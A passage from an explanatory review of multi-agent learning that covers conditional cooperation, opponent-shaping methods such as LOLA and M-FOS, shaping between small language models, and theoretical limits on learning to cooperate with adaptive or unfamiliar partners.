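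The swapped term is the same whatever the partner does, so it cancels out of $\delta_t$. The total therefore measures the agent's own losses, whereas approximate Markov tit-for-tat measured the partner's gains. In the single-round example, each defection against a cooperating agent adds 3. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit through good behaviour, which it could do under consequentialist conditional cooperation.

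The researchers paired the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because PPO had cooperated least when playing a copy of itself. They tested a version of the agent that had finished training and one that was still learning both of its policies. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, they used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and 2 points pass from the player who named the higher one to the other. At the end of training, the joint payoffs were:

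| Game | Highest possible | PPO with a copy | PPO with the trained agent | PPO with the learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who exploits a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0, so a joint payoff of 5.99 means that both players cooperated almost all the time and earned about 3 each. The threat of punishment was essential, because a version of the agent that only cooperated earned 0.7 while PPO earned 3.7.

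The agent taught PPO successfully even while still learning itself. Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat, in contrast, ended in mutual defection when paired with a selfish learner. But Morri and colleagues used only one learning algorithm as the partner in these tests, and set the threshold and the length of punishment by hand. The result for the learning agent in the Traveler's Dilemma is also uncertain, because the payoffs varied widely between runs.

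### When the difficulty is coordination

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a version of Cleanup for two players on a grid of 20 squares. As in the larger game, apples earn points and cleaning up dirt doesn't. Either player can also zap the other, putting it out of action for five rounds. Over five runs, the averages and their spreads were:

| PPO's partner | Joint payoff | Apples collected by PPO | Dirt cleaned by PPO |
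|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of PPO | 14 ± 5 | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 |
| Agent that only cooperates | 18 ± 5 | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 |
| Agent that also punishes | 16 ± 2 | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 |

The spreads overlap, so these runs can't establish that plain cooperation is better. But punishment didn't raise the joint payoff above plain cooperation's, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it raised the joint payoff from 4.4 to 5.99. PPO cleaned the most when its partner punished it. However, the punishing agent tried to zap PPO about 60,000 times during training, nearly twice as often as the agent that only cooperated, and a zapped player can't clean while it is out of action.

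Morri and colleagues explain that good play in CleanUp-Lite depends more on coordination than on preventing exploitation. A player that never cleans soon runs short of apples itself. The highest total may require one player to clean while the other collects, but the players can't discuss who does which. Punishment makes a partner's last action less attractive without showing the partner what to do instead. The Prisoner's Dilemma offers only one alternative action, whereas CleanUp-Lite offers many, and the right one depends on what the other player is doing.

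Littman and Stone's results for Stag Hunt fit this explanation. In this game, the players only need to trust each other to cooperate. Bully, which here cooperates every time, gave both learners something simple to adapt to and earned 2.85 with either one. Godfather's threats worked about as well with the learner that had a memory, but Godfather earned only 1.39 with the learner that had none.

Coordination can also require the teacher to change its behaviour partway through. Brafman and Tennenholtz had two agents push a block, each preferring that the other push hard. A teacher that always pushed gently got the student to push hard but contributed little itself. Results were better with a teacher that pushed gently at first and then hard. The student learned slowly and kept pushing hard, even though easing off would now have earned it more. The timing of the switch mattered a great deal.

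People sometimes teach coordination by example. Cason, Lau and Mui (2013), in *Learning, teaching, and turn taking in the repeated assignment game*, found that players who had successfully taken turns with one partner taught turn-taking to later partners. S# can teach more directly by sending messages that name the plan it proposes for both players.

Being teachable is also safer when the players want the same thing. Schipper proved that in games where one outcome is best for both players, there is a learning rule that reaches that outcome and that neither player can gain by manipulating. The guarantee fails if the same rule also has to work in a wide enough range of other games. An agent in CleanUp-Lite can't rely on this guarantee, because a partner that leads it into doing all the cleaning may be either solving the coordination problem or exploiting the agent.

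## What happens when agents try to influence each other's learning?

Brafman and Tennenholtz's teacher knew its student's learning rule and planned around it, while the student only tried to raise its own payoffs. Often both players could plan this way. *Opponent shaping* means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how a partner learns, even if the partner isn't an opponent in the ordinary sense. Tit-for-tat has a built-in rule to reward cooperation, whereas a shaping agent looks for whatever behaviour leads its partner to learn something profitable to the agent. The partner might learn mutual cooperation or learn to give in to the agent's demands.

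### Looking one step ahead

Write $\theta_1$ for the numbers that define the agent's policy, such as its probability of cooperating after each outcome, and $\theta_2$ for its partner's. Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the total discounted rewards that the two can expect. A naive learner repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest:

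$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\eta_1\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Here $\eta_1$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1$ measures how the agent's reward changes with $\theta_1$ while $\theta_2$ stays fixed. But the partner is about to take a step too, in a direction that depends on $\theta_1$.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added this effect to the update. Their agent, known as LOLA, predicts that its partner will take the naive step $\Delta\theta_2=\eta_2\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, and it tries to maximise its reward after that step:

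$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{T}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$, and ignoring the way $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ itself varies with $\theta_1$, gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\eta_1\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta_1\eta_2\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

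The extra term is the product of how much the agent gains when its partner changes and how much the agent's policy affects the direction of that change.

For example, suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. The agent cooperates with probability $(1+r)/2$ after its partner cooperates and $(1-r)/2$ after its partner defects, so $r=0$ means tossing a coin and $r=1$ means copying the partner. Initially $q=1/2$ and $r=0$, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Raising $r$ makes the agent cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection. These two effects cancel, so its average payoff stays the same and a naive learner has no reason to change $r$.

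The partner's payoff, however, changes with $q$ at the rate $3.5r-1.5$. This rate is negative at $r=0$, so the partner learns to defect, but once $r$ exceeds 3/7 it is positive and the partner learns to cooperate. The agent's own payoff rises with $q$ at the rate 3.5. The extra term is this rate times the coefficient of $r$ in the partner's rate, $3.5\times3.5=12.25$, times the two step sizes. Because the term is positive, a LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal even though this doesn't immediately raise its payoff.

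Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the player it exploits gets −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time and the naive learners 21 percent. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

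Lerer and Peysakhovich had built reciprocity into their agents by hand, whereas these agents only maximised their own rewards. The result surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems.

LOLA also seemed hard to exploit. A player did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its partner used. A LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, and two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues then built an agent that expected its partner to use LOLA and accounted for this when looking ahead. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than another LOLA agent would have. They cautioned that an adversary with a broader search method might still find a weakness.

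A LOLA agent must know its partner's payoffs and policy, although it can estimate the policy from past moves. With estimated policies, the share of own-colour coins in the Coin Game fell to about 60 percent. The agent also looks only one step ahead and assumes that its partner is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

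This false assumption did little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but led to large losses in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Chicken in which two players who both refuse to swerve lose 100 each. A LOLA agent earned 0.94 against a naive learner by driving straight until the learner swerved. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 because both kept driving straight.

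### Shaping over many episodes

Lu and colleagues wanted an agent that could plan beyond its partner's next step without a formula for how the partner learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the whole learning process as a second game, in which each move is a policy for one episode of the original game:

1. The agent observes the policies that both players used in the last episode.
2. It chooses its own policy for the next episode.
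3. The two play the episode, and the agent's payoff counts as its reward for that move.
4. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule.

After 100 episodes, the agent adjusts how it chooses policies so as to raise its total reward over all 100. It learns by trial and error how its partner responds, so it can accept a loss in early episodes if the partner's later behaviour makes up for it. The agent still has to see its partner's policy in these simple games, but in the Coin Game, where the policies are neural networks, it observes past play instead.

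With the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, the averages per round were:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A fixed extortionate strategy can't hold a partner below that level, but M-FOS did so by exploiting the learner's slow adjustment. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection faster than the learner could adapt. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and immediately play a best response to it. Against this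 partner, M-FOS settled on a close approximation of Press and Dyson's extortion and earned −0.71.

The result against LOLA depended on which of two methods the researchers used to train M-FOS, and they reported the better score for each pairing. A genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best, found the strategy that exploited LOLA. With PPO, a gradient-based method, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so the two were cooperating. LOLA therefore resisted exploitation by gradient-based learners but not by a broader search, as Foerster and colleagues had feared.

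M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other under a training schedule that started each agent against only naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because two M-FOS agents that learn from scratch are again two independent learners, whose final behavior depends heavily on where they start. It's less obvious why practice at exploiting naive learners should prepare an agent to cooperate.

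### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation. They call an agent *learning-aware* if it sees enough consecutive episodes to observe its partner learning. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection 0, and exploitation 2 to the defector and −1 to the cooperator. They varied who played whom:

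- *A learning-aware agent with naive learners.* The agent learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting. Mutual defection pays nothing, and a naive learner will cooperate if cooperating raises its payoff even slightly, so the agent can keep most of the gain.
- *Two learning-aware agents that had already learned extortion.* As training continued, both became cooperative.
- *A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents.* The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another, even if they started out always defecting.
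- *A group of learning-aware agents only.* They never escaped mutual defection.

The second result is consistent with the earlier finding that two extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff, because those extortioners had fixed strategies, while these agents were still adjusting theirs. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and an extortion factor of three, an agent that meets an extortioner earns 1 a round if it also extorts, and 1.91 if it always cooperates. Each agent therefore has a reason to demand less, and as both do so, they move towards cooperation.

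In a group with both naive learners and learning-aware agents, the naive learners give extortion a higher return than constant defection, and the learning-aware agents give cooperation a higher return than extortion. Without naive learners, an agent no longer sees anyone learn, so it has no evidence that defecting now makes its partners less cooperative later, or that rewarding them would make them more cooperative.

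Meulemans and colleagues used the same account to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the naive learner still resembles the real partner, which is itself a shaper, so both pressures are present. After many steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real partner, and only the pressure to extort remains.

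The researchers tested this by varying the number of steps. LOLA agents cooperated when they used few steps, but their rewards fell when they used many. The researchers then froze an agent trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new naive learner, which it extorted. The low rewards had therefore come from two agents trying to extort each other, not from simple defection. Adding a term for the partner's actual current policy raised the rewards again. These results are better evidence for the account than the behaviour of the mixed groups, because the researchers removed one of the two pressures and then restored it.

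These experiments used exact formulas for the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues also trained neural networks from sampled games. The networks had a memory that spanned many episodes but no information about which kind of partner they faced. In mixed groups, they again extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same networks ended up defecting when the researchers trained them with M-FOS's update rule. A naive learner averages over a batch of games before it updates, so any one move has little effect on what it learns. The researchers found that M-FOS's rule gave too much weight to the current episode and failed to capture these small effects.

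In CleanUp-Lite, learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. Those partners still earned more than naive learners did with agents trained by other methods, because more cleaning and less zapping left more apples for both. When two learning-aware agents met, they divided the cleaning more evenly.

### Adapting within a single game

Learning-aware agents of this kind need partners that learn on a faster timescale than they do. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the 2026 study in which one agent learned to extort another, did not separate agents by timescale. A network that remembers the whole episode can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The same agent adapts like a naive learner within an episode, and training over many episodes can turn it into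 a shaper.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used, and could remember every earlier round. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

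The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a method they designed themselves. In their method, the agent learns to predict how a game will unfold and chooses its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection:

- The researchers told each agent at the start of a game who its partner was, giving it either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a flag that meant "learning agent".
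- They removed the fixed strategies, so that each agent trained only with another learning agent.

Without the fixed strategies, agents have little reason to learn to adapt to different partners. More surprisingly, the extra information from the labels left both players worse off. An agent with labels doesn't have to infer a partner's strategy from the partner's moves. It can also learn to play one way against fixed strategies and another against learning agents. It may then not adapt to other learners, which leaves them no adaptation to shape.

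To check this explanation, the researchers built up the behaviour in stages. First, they trained a new agent against one that adapts to its partner, and the new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the extorting agent averaged about 1.25 a round, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation. With the prediction-based method, it averaged about 0.9 but still scored higher than its partner.

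The researchers then paired two agents that had learned extortion this way. Each drew the other into cooperating more as an episode went on, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated. Pairs trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

The fixed length of the game is another reason for caution. The researchers say that 100 rounds is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to defect in the last rounds, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

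The agents also don't cooperate with everyone. Partway through training, they were already defecting often against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. Targeted optimality requires this defection, so an unconditional cooperator would do badly with these agents.

The researchers expect their results to matter for large language models, which already learn in context and are trained on a wide range of behaviour. The networks in their experiments were far smaller and were trained only on this game.

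### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. In each round, a model received a description of the game and the previous round's moves, then chose its move by answering with a single letter. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, played five episodes before it updated. It also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could detect changes in its partner's behaviour.

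After training, each pair played 100 more games, with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies (zero-sum) | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with changed payoffs for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

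In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's partner could have earned 1 per round by always defecting. Both models cooperated often at the start of training. The shaper then sharply reduced its own cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. This worked whether the partner initially cooperated in about 75, 50 or 25 percent of rounds, although the more cooperative partners ended up slightly worse off. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play didn't produce the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain it. The final scores come from games played after both models had stopped learning, so they don't show how long the partner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

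The same selfish goal had the opposite effect in Stag Hunt. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, the safe but less rewarding choice. With a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting stag. The shaper can't get more than the stag payoff by exploiting its partner, so leading its partner to hunt stag is best for both.

The cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence, because Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The result shows that a shaper with these payoffs can get a selfish partner to cooperate, but not that a selfish shaper would try to. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperates while its partner defects. The shaper gains by cooperating even with a defector, so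 it has no reason to punish defection by defecting itself.

No shaper in these experiments played another shaper, so the language models faced what Meulemans and colleagues describe as the pressure to extort, without the pressure that turns extortion into cooperation.

### Is shaping a route to cooperation?

A tournament by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, paired shapers with naive learners and with each other. Among the entrants was SHAPER, a method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) that simplifies M-FOS by using one network both to plan the shaping and to play the game. The LOLA agents estimated their partners' policies from past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the averages per round were:

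| Pairing | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 | 4.96 |
| SHAPER and naive learner | 3.53 | 1.57 | 5.10 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 2.90 | 2.60 | 5.50 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 | 2.77 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 | 3.19 |
| SHAPER and LOLA | 1.92 | 1.77 | 3.69 |

Total welfare would be 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation. All three shapers raised it well above 2 when they played a naive learner, but M-FOS kept almost all of the gain. When two different shapers played each other, the result was closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation.

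This fits the account of Meulemans and colleagues, because M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, so they had never met a partner that resisted. Lee and colleagues also trained M-FOS with the schedule that gradually replaces naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Two agents trained together this way earned 2.99 each. Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, spent two-fifths of its initial training with copies of itself, and it also exploits naive learners and cooperates with copies.

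Several research groups have found that shapers exploit naive learners. There is less evidence that a mixed population makes shapers cooperate with each other. It comes mainly from Meulemans and colleagues' work and the 2026 study of in-context learning, which share several authors. Lee and colleagues tried to rebuild the earlier method, for which no code was available. Their version reproduced the extortion but not the cooperation in mixed groups. The fault may lie in their reconstruction, but the cooperation result still lacks independent confirmation.

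A population that cooperates may still treat its weaker members badly. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the naive learners whose presence made cooperation possible were also the ones being extorted. Such partners gained from shaping in CleanUp-Lite, but in the language-model experiment the partner's payoff fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

A partner can limit its losses without becoming a shaper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could switch to constant defection whenever its average payoff fell below its security level, as Powers and Shoham's safety requirement suggests. To keep the partner cooperating, a shaper would then have to leave it an average payoff of at least 1 per round. To get an equal share, the partner would have to refuse unequal offers long enough for the shaper to learn to make better ones, and a naive learner can't hold out in this way.

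Responding in kind is also harder in larger groups. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compared LOLA and another shaping method with agents that judge each other by reputation, based on both their own experience and gossip. Ten agents played a donation game, in which a player can give up some reward to give another player a larger one. The reputation-based agents did significantly better. Newer shaping methods may narrow the gap. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one of them, Advantage Alignment, as able to handle more than two players.

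## Can an agent cooperate with partners it has never met?

A shaping agent learns how to influence its partners by playing many episodes with partners of the same kind. An agent that meets a stranger has only the current game to learn from, and anything it does to learn about the stranger may change how the stranger treats it. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) presents a small game in which this reduces the agent's payoff by a quarter.

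The agent chooses A or B, and its partner chooses A, B or a safe action. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent knows these payoffs but not which of two partners it has. Both partners play versions of grim trigger. The "A partner" plays A until the agent first plays B, and then plays safe forever. The "B partner" does the same with A and B swapped.

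An agent that knew which partner it had would average 2. Without that knowledge, its first move already rules out an average of 2 with one of them. If it opens with A with probability $p$, its long-run average is at most $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ with the A partner and $2-p$ with the B partner. Raising one of these limits lowers the other, so the best average it can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing $p=1/2$.

### Adaptive regret

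External regret does not measure this loss because it holds the partner's moves fixed. Suppose the agent always plays A and is paired with the B partner. The partner plays B once and then plays safe, so the agent earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Against those same moves, always playing B would have earned 2 more points in the first round and nothing extra after that, so average external regret falls to zero. But if the agent had played B from the start, the partner would have kept playing B, and the agent would have averaged 2 instead of 1.

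Loftin and Oliehoek's *adaptive regret* takes the partner's reactions into account. Write $V(\pi,\phi)$ for the agent's long-run average payoff when it plays $\pi$ and its partner plays $\phi$. Let $E$ be a set of alternative strategies, such as "always A" and "always B". Then

$$\text{adaptive regret}=\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi).$$

The agent that always plays A with the B partner has an adaptive regret of 1, and the agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.5 with either partner.

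This measure also corrects how external regret evaluates play against tit-for-tat. An agent that always defects has an adaptive regret of 2, because it averages a payoff of 1, while constant cooperation would average 3.

### The impossibility theorem

It may seem unfair to judge an agent by partners that never forgive, so Loftin and Oliehoek consider *open-ended* partners. With an open-ended partner, each strategy in $E$ has a fixed long-run value, which the agent's average payoff approaches if it commits to that strategy, whatever happened before. The A partner isn't open-ended, because always playing A is worth 2 at the start but only 1 after the agent has played B once.

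Even this much forgiveness is not enough. The main theorem uses a game in which each player picks one of $N$ actions, and the agent gets 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If $N$ is at least 3, then for any learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner against which the agent's adaptive regret is at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as close to zero as one likes. This is only about 0.06 with three actions, but it is 0.32 with ten and approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

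For any given algorithm, the proof constructs a partner that defeats it. Suppose there are ten actions and, first, that the algorithm always eventually settles on one. Against a partner that moves at random, the algorithm has almost certainly settled by some round, and there is some action that it settles on at most a tenth of the time. The new partner moves at random up to that round. Afterwards it still moves at random, except that it plays the rarely chosen action whenever the algorithm has just played it. If the algorithm has settled on any other action, it averages 0.1 forever, although the rarely chosen action would have earned it 1. The algorithm's expected regret is therefore at least about 0.8.

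An algorithm that never stops exploring fails for a different reason. Each time the agent switches to a new action, the partner calculates how long the agent is likely to stay with it. The partner moves at random for that long and would start matching the agent only afterwards. The agent almost always switches again before then, so it sees only random moves and averages 0.1. It would have averaged 1 by staying with any one action. The partner makes the agent less likely to outlast the wait after each switch, which keeps the chance of it ever outlasting one small.

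An algorithm could also decide at random whether it will ever settle. The partner then uses whichever of these two methods causes the agent more regret. Mixing the two kinds of algorithm reduces the guaranteed regret but doesn't remove it, so the general bound is lower than 0.8.

Loftin and Oliehoek also tried a more lenient measure, which compares the agent only with what a strategy could still earn after the worst possible start. In the game with the A and B partners, this removes all the regret, because the agent can get 1 even after a mistake. The change doesn't affect the theorem. With an open-ended partner, no start reduces what a strategy can still earn, so the two measures are equal.

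Loftin and Oliehoek concede that some of the partners in the general proof may be impossible to program. If an algorithm may or may not settle, its partner has to predict a switch that may never come, so the partner's calculation may never end. They left open whether a computable algorithm could avoid adaptive regret against every computable open-ended partner. This gap doesn't affect the results for algorithms that always settle or always keep exploring.

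The partners in the proof also know the agent's algorithm completely, and if they also want to match, their behavior gains them nothing. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners whose reactions make sense given what they believe about the agent. For example, a partner that is certain the agent will always play A has no reason to watch for B, since a simpler strategy earns just as much. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove that an agent can learn to cooperate with all such partners.

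### Partners that an agent can test

Earlier algorithms had guarantees against adaptive partners because their designers assumed that the agent could test a strategy in a limited time. Loftin and Oliehoek call partners that allow this *flexible*. If the agent plays a strategy for $s$ rounds against a flexible partner, its average payoff must differ from the strategy's long-run value by at most $cs^{-r}$ in expectation, where $c$ and $r > 1/4$ are constants that stay the same after every history. De Farias and Megiddo's 2003 algorithm tests strategies over longer and longer periods and has no adaptive regret against flexible partners.

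Some ordinary learners aren't flexible. One is *fictitious play*, which plays a best response to how often its partner has chosen each action. Suppose a partner in the A and B game learns this way and wants to match the agent. If the agent has played A for 1,000 rounds and then tries B, its partner keeps playing A until the agent has played B as often as A. The agent earns nothing from B for 1,000 rounds, although B is worth 2 in the long run. If the agent had played A for a million rounds, it would have to test B for more than a million.

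Limiting the partner's memory can remove this problem, depending on whose moves the partner remembers. If it reacts only to the agent's last five moves, earlier moves no longer affect it once the agent has repeated an action five times. But if it also reacts to its own last move, it can keep defecting forever with a memory of only one round. Grim trigger, for example, can be implemented by defecting whenever either player defected in the previous round, so each of its own defections leads to another.

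*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proves that information carried forward in this way can make low regret impossible, even when strategies depend on only one past round. The paper's measure of regret compares the agent with strategies that can react to the history, and lets all players in the comparison react too. Two tit-for-tat players have no long-run regret by this measure, although their external regret keeps growing. To make low regret achievable, the paper requires the influence of the distant past to fade exponentially. If two histories agree in their last $L$ rounds, the probability of any action after one of them must be at least $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ times its probability after the other, for some $\gamma$ below 1.

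This can be a severe restriction. For two players, one of their efficient algorithms requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8. A partner that cooperates half the time after one history must therefore cooperate at least 43.75 percent of the time after every other history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the agent loses at least 1 point each time it cooperates instead of defecting, and the partner's response is too weak to make up for the loss. Defecting is therefore the best response to every partner the guarantee covers. Stag Hunt is more promising because cooperating with a cooperator gives the highest payoff, and in experiments on such games Liu and colleagues found that minimising their regret could lead to more cooperation.

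Markov games add another difficulty, because an agent has so many policies to test. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, measure *policy regret*, which compares the agent with the best single policy it could have used throughout, again allowing for the partner's reactions. They consider partners that respond to the policies the agent has used in each episode:

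| Assumption about the partner | What the agent can achieve in the worst case |
|---|---|
| It may remember every past policy | Average regret never falls to zero |
| It remembers only a few recent policies | The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode |
| It also responds by a rule that never changes | The agent may have to try nearly every policy |
| It also responds similarly to similar policies | Average regret halves each time the number of episodes quadruples |

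*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains that if a partner remembers the last $m$ policies and follows an unchanging rule, its response settles once the agent has used the same policy for $m$ episodes. Testing every policy this way would take too long, since even a game with ten states, ten steps and two actions per step has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$. The requirement in the last row makes learning feasible because the agent can then learn something about many other policies by testing one.

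### Partners that already cooperate with each other

Surgeons can often operate with a colleague they have never worked with, because they share training and habits. An agent might use the same kind of regularity. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, call a group of agents *socially intelligent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Consistency*: each member keeps its average external regret low, whatever its partner does.
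- *Compatibility*: any two members earn about as much as they would in some single-round Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium Pareto-dominates.

Such an agent can play its part in an agreed equilibrium as long as bad luck could explain its regret. If its regret exceeds that level, the agent switches permanently to a no-regret algorithm.

These conditions suit coordination better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) note that mutual defection is the only outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma that leaves neither player with regret. Since it is also the only single-round equilibrium, two socially intelligent agents would defect and still count as compatible.

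An agent may know that its partner belongs to a socially intelligent group and still not know how to cooperate with it. The group might, for example, open every game with a secret sequence of moves and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an outsider. The 2024 work therefore lets the agent watch the group first. In the final version, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025), the agent sees records of $K$ complete games between members, including the players' *types*, which determine their payoffs. The agent then plays with a new member whose type it doesn't know.

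The agent is scored by its *altruistic regret*, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below the partner's lowest payoff across the equilibria that the compatibility condition allows. How much the agent can learn depends on which conditions the group meets.

If the members are only consistent, even unlimited records may not help. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on the other player's move. The members then have no reason to prefer either move, so their behaviour need not reveal their types. One type might earn 4 when the agent plays B and 2 when it plays A, while another earns the reverse. The agent can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, its partner earns 2 points less each round.

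If the members are only compatible, a single mistake can end cooperation for the rest of the game, so the agent has to imitate them perfectly. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a group that uses a handshake of $k$ rounds. Each player's first $k-1$ moves form a challenge, and the other player must give the one correct answer in round $k$. If the handshake lasts seven rounds and the challenge uses ten of the eleven available actions, there are a million possible challenges. The agent knows only the answers it has seen. The lower bound on its regret doesn't start to fall until it has about a million records, and each extra handshake round multiplies that number by ten.

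If the members are both consistent and compatible, handshakes are still possible, but they can take up only about as large a share of the game as the regret limit allows. The agent also no longer has to imitate its partners throughout. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a strategy called *imitate-then-commit*:

1. The agent imitates a typical member for the first $\tilde T$ rounds.
2. It counts how often each pair of moves occurred.
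3. It draws one of the partner's moves at random, in proportion to how often the partner made it.
4. For the rest of the game, it chooses its own moves with the frequencies that accompanied the partner's chosen move.

For example, suppose both players chose A in half of the first rounds and B in the other half. The agent then picks A or B at random and stays with it, and a consistent partner will come to match it. More generally, by repeating the move the agent drew, the partner could keep earning its earlier average, on average over the possible draws. Because the partner has low regret, it will do about that well or better.

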